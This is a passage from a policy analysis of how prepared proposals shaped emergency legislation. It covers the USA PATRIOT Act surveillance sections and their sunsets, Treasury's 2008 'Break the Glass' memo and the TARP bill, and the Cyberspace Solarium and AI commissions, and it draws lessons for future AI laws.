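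Section 215, on business records, expanded a narrow power from 1998. Before the Act, the FBI could ask the FISA court for records from airlines and other carriers, hotels, storage firms and car rental companies if it had specific facts suggesting that the customer was a foreign agent. Section 215 covered "any tangible things" held by anyone, and the FBI only had to show that it wanted them for a terrorism or counterintelligence investigation. The Justice Department had asked for the power to issue subpoenas without a judge's review. Congress insisted on a court order, but the scope of the power was still largely new.

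The last change, Section 218, relaxed the rule on the purpose of surveillance. Courts and the Justice Department had long read FISA to require that gathering foreign intelligence be the "primary purpose" of a wiretap, so that prosecutors could not use the secret court to avoid the stricter rules for criminal cases. Grewe (2004), in *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing*, a study for the commission that investigated the attacks, describes a long argument inside the department in 1995 over how much agents working on intelligence could tell prosecutors. None of the offices involved objected to the primary-purpose test itself, so Section 218 looks newer than the other requests.

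| Section | What the Justice Department asked for | What Congress enacted | Expiry date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 206, roving wiretaps | Use in intelligence cases | As requested | Yes |
| 215, business records | Subpoenas without a judge | Orders from the FISA court | Yes |
| 216, internet call records | Telephone rules applied to the internet | The same, excluding contents, with a report on Carnivore | No |
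| 218, purpose of surveillance | Intelligence as "a" purpose | Intelligence as a "significant" purpose | Yes |

### How much of the Act was old

The closest thing to a count of the Act's older proposals comes from Dinh, its main drafter. Wong reports him as saying that the department compiled about fifty proposals, most of which Congress or the government had already considered in some form. Critics agreed about this history but drew a different conclusion. In History News Network's *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005), a New York Law School professor recalled that many observers saw the bill as a collection of extreme proposals that earlier Congresses had repeatedly rejected.

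The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, went further when it posted the Department of Justice's *Mobilization Against Terrorism Act of 2001 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2001) with a note saying that such a detailed document proved the department had "sat on this bill" for some time. This probably overstates the case, since Dinh's account suggests that officials assembled the bill in about a week from a stock of separate proposals, which would also explain the detail.

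Only part of the Act came from the department's old requests. The Democratic staff's notes cover 25 sections in the title on surveillance. They describe six as the same as the administration's proposal, eleven as narrower or otherwise changed, and eight as additions by Congress. (Eight is slightly too high, because the department's first draft opened with one of those sections, on wiretaps in terrorism cases.) Outside that title, members added border staff, payments to the families of dead rescue workers and protection for immigrants whose relatives had died in the attacks. The blogger gabsherm writes that existing surveillance proposals became the Act's "backbone". That is fair for the surveillance title, but nobody could have written the sections for victims' families before the attacks.

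Gabsherm also notes that the proposals came from inside the government, which matters for advocacy groups that hope to supply their own. Civil liberties groups met on September 14 and soon published a ten-point statement, "In Defense of Freedom", which more than 150 organisations endorsed. It asked Congress to deliberate calmly and respect the Constitution but contained no statutory language, so members who agreed with it still had to work from the Justice Department's text.

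### Did the powers fit the failure?

Bob Barr, a Georgia Republican, raised the main objection at the September hearing when he asked Chertoff whether the department was using an emergency to obtain powers that Congress had already refused it, many of which applied to all crimes. Having proposals ready makes this easy, because officials can present what they already wanted as the answer to whatever has just happened. Critics later made a similar complaint about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the corporate accounting law of 2002.

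Nadler gave the earlier example of the Oklahoma City bombing, after which Congress tightened immigration law although the bomber turned out to be an American. In 2001 members also tried to use the bill for matters with little connection to the attacks, including internet gambling and the professional conduct of federal prosecutors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism* (2001), but those two attempts failed.

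Ashcroft told the House Judiciary Committee that his draft was "not a wish list", according to the hearing transcript, *Administration's Draft Anti-Terrorism Act of 2001* (2001). But when Howard Coble, a North Carolina Republican, asked whether the new powers could have prevented the attacks, Ashcroft said there was "absolutely no guarantee".

Ashcroft testified in April 2004 that a legal "wall" between intelligence agents and criminal investigators, which the Clinton Justice Department had set out in 1995, kept them from sharing what they knew in the summer of 2001. Grewe, a member of the 9/11 Commission's staff, later tested this claim against the case of Khalid al Mihdhar, one of the hijackers. In June 2001 an FBI analyst met agents in New York who were investigating the bombing of the USS *Cole*, a Navy destroyer. She showed them surveillance photographs from a meeting that Mihdhar had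 attended in Malaysia but refused to explain them, citing the wall, and a CIA analyst who was present and knew more said nothing.

The analyst was following warnings on National Security Agency (NSA) reports against passing the contents to criminal investigators without permission. The NSA had put the warnings on all its reports about Bin Laden because sorting out which ones needed them was too much trouble. The 1995 rules did not cover those reports. In late August, when the FBI learned that Mihdhar had entered the country, the analyst told a *Cole* investigator that he could not join the search, even though she had already received permission to share the NSA's information with criminal agents.

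Grewe concluded that "there was no legal reason why the information could not have been shared". The Federation of American Scientists' *The Wall* (2009) infers that changing the law may not have been the solution if the law was not the problem.

Zacarias Moussaoui's case is similar. Immigration officers arrested him in August 2001 after flight instructors became suspicious, and the FBI's Minneapolis office wanted to search his laptop. Headquarters doubted that the FBI had grounds for a criminal warrant, so agents sought a FISA warrant, but they could not link him to a foreign power. Nobody then reconsidered a criminal warrant, although no rule prevented it. At the hearing, Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican, described a suspect whose story closely matched Moussaoui's and asked whether the administration would make such searches easier. Ashcroft replied that the draft did not change the standard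 for search warrants.

In 2004 Congress removed the requirement to show a link to a foreign power when the suspect is a foreigner engaged in international terrorism. This is known as the "lone wolf" power. The Justice Department had not needed to use it by late 2009, according to testimony in the Cato Institute's *Reauthorization of the Patriot Act*.

Defenders of the Act reply that it closed gaps officials had known about for years. Chertoff told the committee that most of the techniques were 20 or 30 years old and that the draft applied them consistently to new technology. Some of the barriers were real, and Howard Berman, a California Democrat who had doubts about much of the draft, agreed that prosecutors should be able to tell intelligence agencies about a planned attack that came up before a grand jury. Wong notes that the National Commission on Terrorism had recommended some of the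 same measures before the attacks, so not every old proposal came from officials who wanted more power.

The defence is also stronger on the wall than Grewe's conclusion suggests. Agents had good reason to be cautious, because a deputy director of the FBI had once warned them that talking to prosecutors without permission was a "career stopper". The department issued guidance encouraging more sharing in 1995, February 2000 and August 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fingers Point at an Intelligence ‘Wall’*, yet the confusion continued. If three sets of guidance had not worked, a clear change in the statute was reasonable to try. But this argument supports only the sections on sharing information, which made up a small part of the Act. It does little to justify section 213, which let police delay telling people about a search in any criminal case.

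### What the expiry dates did

Chris Cannon, a Utah Republican, asked at the September hearing for a serious sunset clause, so that Congress could review the new powers after some experience with them. Neither the administration's draft nor the Senate's bill had one. At a meeting of congressional leaders on October 17, a White House envoy demanded that they remove the sunset clause from the House bill. Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, recalled that Speaker Dennis Hastert told the envoy to shut up or get out.

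The final Act set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire on December 31, 2005. Investigators could still use them after that date for offences committed earlier. The provisions on delayed notice of searches and internet call records had no expiry date, although both applied far beyond terrorism cases.

In 2004, the 9/11 Commission called for a "full and informed debate" before any renewal of the act's expiring powers (The Washington Times, 2004) and said that the executive branch should have to justify keeping each one. The debate fell well short of this. *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society* describes a bitter argument in which the administration warned that any change would bring disaster, yet released almost none of the details needed to judge the powers. In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent. It set the other two, on roving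 wiretaps and business records, to expire at the end of 2009 along with the lone-wolf power.

As that date approached, Senator Russ Feingold, the only senator who had voted against the Act in 2001, had a bill ready to narrow the powers, but it never received a vote. Congress extended all three with few changes, eventually to June 1, 2015.

Most of the public did not know how the government was using section 215. From May 2006, two months after the renewal, the FISA court secretly ordered phone companies under section 215 to hand over records of their customers' calls in bulk. Brookings' *Beyond Snowden* (2016) describes how the NSA used a secret interpretation of the Act to build a nationwide database of these records. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents about the program in 2013. Leahy said neither party had expected officials to go so far beyond what Congress had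 written.

Bendix and Quirk (2016) still judged that the Act as a whole had balanced security and privacy, but even they singled out this section. A summary of their paper, Brookings' *Institutional Failure in Surveillance Policymaking*, urged Congress to revisit the section and to brief members outside the intelligence committees too.

The 2015 deadline worked better because members finally knew what they were voting on. In May a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. The Senate could not agree on an extension, the powers lapsed on June 1, and President Barack Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day. The act restored the powers until December 2019 but banned bulk collection. Phone companies would keep the records, and the government could search them only with a court order naming a specific person, account or device. The law also required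 the government to publish the FISA court's important rulings, at least in summary, which made it harder to keep another interpretation secret.

Congress was able to use a sunset clause to press for these changes, but for eight years it had used each deadline mainly to renew powers it did not fully understand. Congress would face the same problem with a temporary AI law if the agency using it could keep its methods secret, so such a law needs a reporting requirement as well as an expiry date. In March 2020 the three powers lapsed again, after the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal.

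## The bank rescue of 2008

On October 3, 2008, 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, Congress authorized the Treasury Department to spend up to $700 billion to rescue the financial system. The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which Treasury officials had presented as a way to buy bad mortgage assets from banks. They had compared this plan with its alternatives in a memorandum that spring. But unlike the Justice Department in 2001, they had no stock of proposals that Congress already knew, and the House voted down the bill's first version. Eleven days after the Act passed, Treasury announced that it would spend $250 billion on shares in banks, and in November it dropped the plan to buy mortgage assets.

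### The "Break the Glass" memorandum

As house prices fell in 2007, banks lost money on mortgages and on the securities that Wall Street had built from them. The losses reduced the banks' capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose money. *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton 2018), an account by three officials who took part, reports that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked his staff in February 2008 to work out options with the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The need for options became more urgent in March, when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed over a weekend.

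Two Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote the memorandum, which they called the "Break the Glass" Bank Recapitalization Plan. In *The Financial Crisis*, Swagel (2009) recalls that they discussed more than a dozen versions around the Treasury and with the Fed. The result was ten pages long, and Paulson took it to Fed chairman Ben Bernanke on April 15. Ten years later, in Marketplace's *The man in charge of TARP* (2018), Kashkari described it as "No details just concepts".

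Kashkari and Swagel set out four main options and imagined a fund of $500 billion. They had in mind an outside estimate that US financial institutions would lose $250 billion on mortgage securities. A note by the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, which the blogger alfredkewl (2013) reposted in *CNBC*, quotes two drawbacks they listed for buying assets: the purchases would not help homeowners, and banks might still not lend. The other arguments in this table come from the officials' later accounts.

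| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Buy banks' bad assets | Takes doubtful assets off their books, and the announcement alone may raise prices | Does nothing for homeowners by itself, and banks may still not lend |
| Insure the assets | Needs little money at the start and attracts less opposition | Hides the subsidy, since charging too little for insurance is like overpaying for the asset |
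| Buy shares in banks | Each dollar of new capital can support $8 to $12 of lending | Makes the government a part-owner, which could frighten private investors |
| Refinance risky mortgages with a federal guarantee | Reduces defaults, so the banks' assets gain value | Spends public money on people who borrowed more than they could afford |

Paulson preferred to buy assets because he disliked anything that resembled nationalisation. He also thought a large government buyer would push prices up, letting banks value their remaining assets more highly and restoring confidence.

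### Why Treasury did not ask for the power

Every option needed a new law. *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response* (Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt, 2018) explains that in 2008 no federal agency could buy troubled assets or put capital into even an ordinary bank. The three had been the top lawyers at the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed and the Treasury. Paulson and Bernanke shelved the memo. Kashkari recalled that they found it reasonable but thought members of Congress would call them crazy if they asked for such powers in April.

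The economy was still growing that spring, and tax rebates from an earlier stimulus law had only begun to reach households. Relations between the Democratic leaders of Congress and President George W. Bush's staff were poor. Swagel thought it even less likely that Congress would create a $500 billion fund for Treasury to hold in reserve. Officials also feared that a refusal by Congress would set off the collapse they were trying to prevent. They concluded that Congress would act only after Paulson and Bernanke could say that disaster was imminent, by which time it might be too late.

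Congress did grant emergency powers before a collapse that summer, at least when two well-known firms were visibly in trouble. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that bought and guaranteed mortgages, came under severe pressure in early July. On July 13 Paulson asked Congress for authority to put public money into them and for a stronger regulator, which the administration had tried and failed to get in 2006. Congress passed the bill, which became law on July 30. In September the regulator used the new law to take control of both companies, much sooner than anyone at Treasury had expected. Asking for a general bank fund in April would have been much harder, but Treasury never tested how much of such a fund Congress might have accepted during the summer.

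### The three-page bill

Lehman failed on Monday, September 15. The next day the Fed rescued AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, with an emergency loan. Savers considered investments in money market funds as safe as cash, but one large fund had lent to Lehman and could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors withdrew about $200 billion from money market funds within two weeks. The funds stopped lending to companies, some of which told Treasury that they might not be able to pay their staff.

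On Wednesday Paulson told his staff that any rescue had to be simple, overwhelming and explicitly approved by Congress. They worked late into the night with the Fed on options that were familiar to Swagel from the spring. At 8:30 on Thursday morning Paulson and Bernanke joined a conference call to outline the plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suddenly, those bailout buckets looked too small*. That evening they asked congressional leaders for authority to buy the banks' bad assets, and on Saturday, September 20, Treasury sent Congress three pages of bill text.

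The text would have let the Treasury secretary buy up to $700 billion of "mortgage-related assets" over two years, on whatever terms he chose, from any financial institution headquartered in the United States. He would have had to consider market stability and taxpayers' interests, and report to Congress. The most controversial section provided that his decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency". Swagel says officials meant the text as a starting point for negotiation, but he came to see its brevity as a communication mistake.

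Treasury's April memo was a ten-page comparison of options. Treasury wrote the three-page bill after Lehman failed, and a chart in Swagel's paper, which he took from Kashkari, places "Legislation drafted" after the failures of Lehman and AIG. The amount also changed between the memo and the bill. Kashkari told Marketplace that officials wanted as much authority as they could get, and that the $700 billion reflected Paulson's judgment of what Congress would accept. People who cite TARP as a model for AI policy can easily confuse the two documents. The blogger gabsherm, for example, writes that TARP's terms came largely from a three-page proposal that Treasury had drafted months before the crisis.

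*Break the Glass* (McCormick 2023) is more accurate in saying that the April plan "formed the bones" of TARP. Gabsherm is also right that the short bill did much to set the terms of the negotiation, since Swagel thought the bill's core survived into the Act. But the bill was only days old when the negotiation began. On the steps of readiness, the April memo was somewhere between an idea and a white paper, because it had a sum of money and a choice of methods but no statutory language.

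### Defeat and passage

Paulson and Bernanke testified on September 23 and 24. PBS (2008) reported that by then the public had flooded Congress with complaints by phone and email. Members of Congress told Kashkari that the calls were 99 to one against the bill. Treasury and the leaders of both parties agreed on a longer text late on Saturday, September 27, but on Monday the House rejected it by 228 votes to 205.

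The S&P 500 fell 8.8 percent that day, wiping out more than $1 trillion in market value. Calls to members then became more evenly divided, according to Kashkari. The Senate passed an amended bill on October 1, and the House approved it on October 3 by 263 votes to 171. Bush signed it the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Auction Basics*.

### What Congress added

The Act kept the $700 billion but split it in half. Treasury could use $250 billion immediately and another $100 billion without further involvement from Congress, but it had to return to Congress before using the remaining $350 billion. Congress also set an expiry date for the program and raised the limit on federal deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000 per depositor.

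The Government Accountability Office, a new special inspector general and a panel appointed by Congress would oversee how Treasury used the TARP money.

Swagel writes that members of Congress cared most about executive pay, but they settled for fairly modest limits. Firms that took part had to meet "appropriate standards" for pay and governance, and Treasury filled in most of the details. When Treasury later bought shares in banks, it capped severance payments for senior executives and required that banks be able to recover bonuses based on inaccurate accounts.

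Congress also required Treasury to help homeowners whose mortgages it acquired, which partly met the first objection in the April memo. Kashkari and Swagel had predicted "enormous political pressure" on that point five months earlier, but the three-page bill had offered homeowners nothing specific.

Two of the additions hindered the purchase of bad assets, which was what Congress thought it was voting for. Congressional staff insisted that any firm selling assets to the government also give it warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. Treasury planned to buy the assets through reverse auctions, in which sellers compete by offering lower prices. If a security was worth $10 and the warrant that came with it $2, the seller would ask for $12. Since each firm's warrants had a different value, officials could not easily compare bids for identical securities.

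The other troublesome rule prevented Treasury from paying more for a security than the seller had paid. It was meant to stop speculators from profiting. But a hedge fund that bought a security cheaply from a bank could not then have sold it to Treasury at a higher price, so the rule discouraged investors from taking bad assets off banks' books in the meantime. Swagel says he and his colleagues explained this to congressional staff without success. He is persuasive on both points, although he was defending his own department's plan and admits that his account will look defensive.

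### From bad assets to bank shares

Markets kept falling after the Act passed. The Dow Jones index lost 18 percent in a week, and banks became even more reluctant to lend to one another. Jester and colleagues calculated that American banks held about $2 trillion of distressed assets, so even hundreds of billions of dollars in purchases might not be enough. There were more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities to price. Advisers told Treasury that it could not run even a small test auction before December.

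Buying shares was faster, and Treasury could offer every bank the same terms. Officials had been working on a plan to match investments by private buyers, but by October few banks could find any. Between October 9 and 13, the staff revised the plan so that Treasury would invest alone. On October 13, the heads of the nine largest banks came to Treasury and accepted its investments, and Treasury announced the program the next day.

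The government had no power to force a healthy bank to take its money, so it offered attractive terms. It bought preferred shares that paid a dividend of 5 percent for five years and 9 percent after that, and that gave it almost no vote in running the bank. Swagel credits these investments, along with new federal guarantees of bank debt, with stabilising the system that month. One measure of banks' fear of lending to each other fell from nearly 3.5 percentage points to about 1, still twice its level before Lehman failed. According to McCormick, TARP eventually invested roughly $245 billion in more than 700 institutions. Jester and colleagues write that the bank investments made an overall profit.

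One clause in the Act allowed Treasury to change course. The clause defined "troubled assets" as mortgages and related securities, plus "any other financial instrument" that the secretary, after consulting the Fed chairman, judged necessary to buy for the stability of the markets. Jester and colleagues had doubts about relying on asset purchases alone and wanted the law to give Treasury broad authority. Treasury later used the same clause to support car manufacturers.

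Swagel argues that even the three-page bill would have allowed the investments, because shares in a company that issues mortgages could count as a mortgage-related asset. This reading seems strained, and a court might well have rejected it if the bill had not also barred courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions. The wording that Congress enacted gave the investments a much safer legal basis.

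### What the preparation achieved

The memo saved officials time twice. They already had a list of options when markets were collapsing in September, and they already knew the case for buying shares when asset purchases proved too slow in October. By then, people at the Treasury and the Fed had also been discussing these choices together for six months.

The plan to prevent foreclosures went unused for even longer. Treasury staff developed a proposal in October 2007 to subsidise lower mortgage payments, but they lacked the political support and money for it. The Obama administration adopted a refined version in March 2009. A prepared proposal can survive a change of party in the White House, though many families lost their homes in the 17 months before this one was adopted.

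Treasury had done much less to prepare Congress and the public. The memo was confidential, so no member had studied it, agreed to sponsor a bill or explained the idea to voters. Swagel believes his September 25 post on an economist's blog was the only detailed public defence of the asset plan, and he accepts that Treasury did not try hard enough. Officials also had to frighten Congress into acting without frightening investors, which Kashkari said muddled their message.

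Waiting for the crisis may have made it worse. Treasury had decided that Congress would act only if Paulson and Bernanke warned of a collapse, and in September they did, first in private and then on television. Swagel thinks the way they proposed the plan and the struggle over it in Congress must have contributed to the sudden fall in spending that autumn, but he leaves the size of the effect to later research. He adds that a more gradual approach would probably not have prevented the fall.

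No one had prepared to run the program either. The secretary chose Kashkari to lead it only as Congress was about to approve it. Kashkari had guessed that he would need a dozen staff, but within six months Treasury had hired 140. A similar lack of preparation could matter if an AI law gave new emergency powers to a small agency such as CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models.

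### Broad authority and its price

Alvarez and colleagues argue that Congress should write emergency powers broadly because each crisis differs from the last. The laws in force in 2007 dealt mainly with failing banks, but the panic began among firms and markets that had barely existed when Congress wrote those laws. They think narrow laws make a crisis longer and more expensive. All three worked for agencies that wanted more freedom to act, but TARP supports their point. If the law had authorised only asset purchases, Treasury would have been left with auctions it could not start until December.

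The Act's broad wording also made it easier to pass. Many economists favoured buying bank shares from the start, but Swagel is certain that no House Republican would have voted for a bill that opponents could call nationalisation, and that Democrats would not have passed such an unpopular measure alone. The wording let members vote for a plan to buy troubled mortgage assets while allowing Treasury to buy bank shares instead.

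The main objection to the act is that it gave the Treasury secretary too much discretion. During the debate, one senator who had helped to create the inspector general's post warned that waste was inevitable with $700 billion available and one person "sort of deciding where it goes", according to Vote Smart's *Economic Stabilization Act*. Davis Polk's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008), a law firm's note to clients, described the secretary's discretion as "extraordinary". When Paulson abandoned asset purchases on November 12, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, pointed out that Congress had granted the money for those purchases.

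Swagel insists that Paulson meant to buy assets and did not mislead Congress. But Jester and colleagues write that after the House defeat and before the final vote, Paulson agreed with them that he would probably need to put capital into banks, and told Bush so. Baker (2008), an economist writing three days after the Act passed, cited a *Washington Post* report that Paulson had told Bush that week there was "no Plan B". Baker argued that Paulson could easily have designed a plan to invest in banks. Paulson's staff had listed that option in April. Paulson may still have hoped to buy assets as well, but members voted without knowing how much his thinking had changed.

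The change of plan damaged trust that Treasury needed again. By early November officials doubted that Congress would release the other half of the money, and they knew they could not request it for one purpose and then spend it on another. They decided they would have to set aside $50 billion to prevent foreclosures. Dividing the money into instalments therefore gave Congress some influence over how Treasury used its discretion. The effect of oversight reports was less obvious. In April 2009 the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) was still asking, as it had in its first report, what Treasury's strategy was.

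Congress later took back some of the agencies' freedom. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, gave regulators a new way to close large failing financial firms but barred the Fed from lending to a single failing firm, as it had done with AIG. The rescue Act of 2008 had already stopped Treasury from using its emergency fund to guarantee money market funds again, as it had done that September. Alvarez and colleagues regret the loss of these tools, which officials will have to ask Congress for if they need them in the next crisis.

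## Two commissions that wrote bill text for the annual defense bill

In 2018 Congress tried a more open kind of preparation than the Treasury's 2008 plan, which no member of Congress had seen. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2019, which President Donald Trump signed on August 13, 2018, created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, to work out a strategy against major cyberattacks, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Both wrote reports and bill text, and intended much of the text for later defense bills. The cyber commission got 25 of its recommendations into law within ten months of publishing them, without a disaster to prompt Congress. By then, though, many of the 25 had been reduced to requests for studies.

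### Lawmakers as commissioners

Section 1652 of the 2019 act required the cyber commission to compare strategies for defending the country, according to *Senate Hearing 116-458*. Four of its 14 commissioners were sitting members of Congress. Senator Angus King, a Maine independent, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, co-chaired the commission. Senator Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, and Representative Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, also served. From April 2019 the commissioners met nearly every Monday that Congress was in session, 30 times in all.

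They published their report, with 82 recommendations, on March 11, 2020. In July their staff sent the relevant committees the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Legislative Proposals* (2020), which contains 54 draft bills and resolutions and runs to more than 250 pages. Mark Montgomery, the executive director, wrote in a covering letter that the commissioners had neither edited nor approved the drafts, but the accompanying press release, reproduced on the commission's page for its *Legislative Proposals*, described them as the commissioners' consensus. This ambiguity was probably convenient, because a senator could support the report without having to defend every clause of the drafts.

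The drafts had reached the bill-text step of readiness, and the commissioners could complete the next two steps themselves because they included sponsors from both parties and had a vehicle in mind. Members used the drafts when the armed services committees wrote their bills, when those committees considered amendments, and on the floor. On July 21 Langevin and Gallagher led the adoption of 11 floor amendments based on the report, according to ProPublica's *Statements about H.R.7331*. The trade magazine FCW (2020) reported that by August the House version contained nearly two dozen of the recommendations, while the Senate had taken up somewhat fewer.

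### What entered the defense act for 2021

Counts of the commission's recommendations in the final bill differ slightly. King's office announced 26 on December 3, in *Solarium Co-Chairs Welcome 26 Recommendations in 2021 National Defense Authorization Act* (2020). FDD (2020), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, counted 25 of the 52 that needed legislation. After the bill became law, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2021) counted 27 provisions drawn from 25 recommendations. Congressional committees, members and staff had added another 50 cyber provisions, so the commission supplied about a third of the law's cyber provisions.

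The commission got nearly half of its legislative agenda into one bill, which is a remarkable result. But by its own descriptions, 11 of the 27 provisions order a study, report or assessment, and four more order a plan or strategy. Several were originally stronger.

| What the July 2020 draft would have done | What the act did |
|---|---|
| Establish a National Cyber Director | Created the post and an office |
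| Let the federal cyber defense agency issue subpoenas | Let it do so to find the owners of vulnerable systems |
| Establish an integrated cyber center in that agency | Ordered a report on the idea |
| Require defense contractors to join a threat intelligence program | Ordered a study of whether this was feasible |
| Require searches for intruders on defense contractors' networks | Ordered a study of whether this was feasible |
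| Require companies to report cyber incidents | Nothing |
| Make sellers of finished products liable for security flaws | Nothing |

These are examples of the shrinking that Kingdon described, and a study provokes little opposition. It can still be useful, since an agency that has to report on an idea may build support for it. But a count of adopted recommendations gives a feasibility study the same weight as a new White House office.

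### The National Cyber Director

The idea behind the commission's most prominent success predated the commission. Langevin told the House on December 7, 2020, that the provision came from more than ten years of thought and advocacy, according to the Congressional Record (2020). The White House had a cybersecurity coordinator until 2018, when the national security adviser, John Bolton, abolished the job. The commission wanted a stronger replacement, a Senate-confirmed director who would lead planning for major cyberattacks and check whether each agency's budget fitted the national strategy.

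Langevin introduced the National Cyber Director Act on June 25, 2020, before the staff's volume came out, with two other Democrats and three Republicans, including Gallagher. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 7331* (2020), went to four committees, any of which could have stopped it by not acting on it. Putting the proposal in the defense bill offered a way around them. The House passed its version of the defense bill, which included the director position, by 295 votes to 125 on July 21, as The Hill's *House-passed defense spending bill includes provision establishing White House cyber czar* reported. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked only for a study of the idea, according to Nextgov's *Defense Authorization Act Clears Key Subcommittee in the House* (2020).

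Negotiators from the two chambers therefore had to choose between creating the post and studying it, and they created it. King and Gallagher gave particular credit to Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who chaired the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. The Hill noted that cyberattacks on hospitals and on COVID-19 research had also increased support for the idea that year. Still, there was no single shock comparable to thalidomide or September 11.

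### SolarWinds and the incident reporting law

On December 13, 2020, the public learned that hackers had inserted malicious code into software updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company, and used it to enter federal agencies' networks. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian intelligence. Most of the dates are inconsistent with the claim, sometimes made by people who argue for preparing policy in advance, that the commission's success was a response to this attack.

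| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 11, 2020 | The commission publishes 82 recommendations |
| July 2020 | Its staff publish 54 drafts, and the House passes its defense bill |
| December 3, 2020 | Negotiators issue the final text of the defense bill |
| December 13, 2020 | The SolarWinds attack becomes public |
| January 1, 2021 | The Senate completes the override of Trump's veto, 81 to 13 |
| March 15, 2022 | The incident reporting law takes its place in the statute book |

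The SolarWinds attack could not have led Congress to put the new office in the bill, because all 27 provisions were in the final text ten days before the attack was disclosed, and both chambers had already passed the bill by then. The attack may have given a few members another reason to override Trump's veto, but he had vetoed the bill over other matters, including legal protection for social media companies. It could also have affected how seriously the government took the new office.

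The attack had a better chance of helping the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which President Joe Biden signed as part of a large spending law. CIRCIA requires companies in sectors such as energy, water and health to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The blogger gabsherm writes that the law drew heavily on the commission's recommendations. The commission's staff had published a proposal for a national incident reporting law five months before SolarWinds, though it took up only four pages of the volume.

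Even with a draft available, Congress took 15 months after SolarWinds to pass the incident reporting law. In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the East Coast's fuel, yet negotiators left incident reporting out of the defense act for 2022. Members and companies disagreed about who should have to report and how quickly. The same questions divide supporters of AI incident reporting, and neither a draft nor a crisis settles them. Congress left many of them to CISA, which got up to three and a half years to write the rules. By contrast, Congress created the post of National Cyber Director, which imposed no duty on any company, in under ten months and without a crisis.

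### Were 80 percent of the recommendations implemented?

Gabsherm also writes that the government implemented roughly 80 percent of the commission's recommendations over the following five years. The number seems to come from the commission's successor. CPO Magazine's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission* reports that the commission closed as a government body in late 2021 and continued as a nonprofit project. The project has kept grading progress each year.

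In 2024 the project rated 48 percent of the recommendations as implemented and another 32 percent as "nearing implementation". A recommendation counts as implemented if it is in an enacted law or an executive order, or is the subject of some other definitive action. The two groups add up to 80 percent, but that overstates the share implemented, because the second group includes measures that are only partly in force and others still in a bill with a clear path to approval.

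It has since fallen. FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) put only 35 percent in the top group and 34 percent in the next. Nearly a quarter of the recommendations that had been fully implemented had lost that status. The report blamed cuts to CISA's staff and budget, a reorganisation that scattered the State Department's cyber experts, and the abolition of a council through which companies shared information with the government. The National Cyber Director's office survived, but the report criticised its lack of power to change how agencies spent their money, since it could only review their budgets.

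King and Montgomery helped lead both the commission and the project that grades it, so they have an interest in the result, but the grades are more believable because they reported a decline. The percentages also cover recommendations to agencies and the president, so they are a poor measure of how often Congress uses prepared text. The lowest grade comes close to defining a policy stockpile, because it is for recommendations that face serious obstacles but are "ready to be taken up if future crises spur action".

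### The commission on artificial intelligence

The AI commission, which worked from 2018 to 2021, had no members of Congress. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Congress first asked for a report within six months, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018). The commissioners then published their advice in batches, which gave Congress material for each year's defense bill. In 2020, the commission sent one batch of 35 recommendations to Congress and the president, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Delivers Latest Recommendations To White House, Congress*.

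NSCAI's final report, in March 2021, came with draft legislative text. The staff then spent six months trying to get specific proposals into the next defense act, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. They had no member of Congress like King or Langevin on the commission to offer an amendment in committee, so they had to persuade members who had not spent a year on the subject.

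Congress adopted some of the commission's ideas in weaker form. The commission wanted a National AI Research Resource, which would give academic researchers computing power and data that only large companies could afford. In the defense act for 2021, Congress set up a task force to plan one. Axios (2024) reported that members later tried to authorise the resource itself in the defense act for 2025, but that the final text left it out. Congress also never created the academy the commission proposed to train technologists for government service.

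Another proposal was for a steering committee of senior Pentagon and intelligence officials to oversee emerging technology. The 2021 act allowed the secretary of defense to set up such a committee but did not require it. Four years later Congress returned to the idea, this time to address AGI.

### The Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI

On July 31, 2025, Senator Rounds introduced a short bill for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) defined AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". Negotiators put a revised version into the defense act for 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1535, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gives the committee a vaguer name. The section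 still mentions AGI several times but no longer defines it, so the committee can decide for itself how close current models are to AGI.

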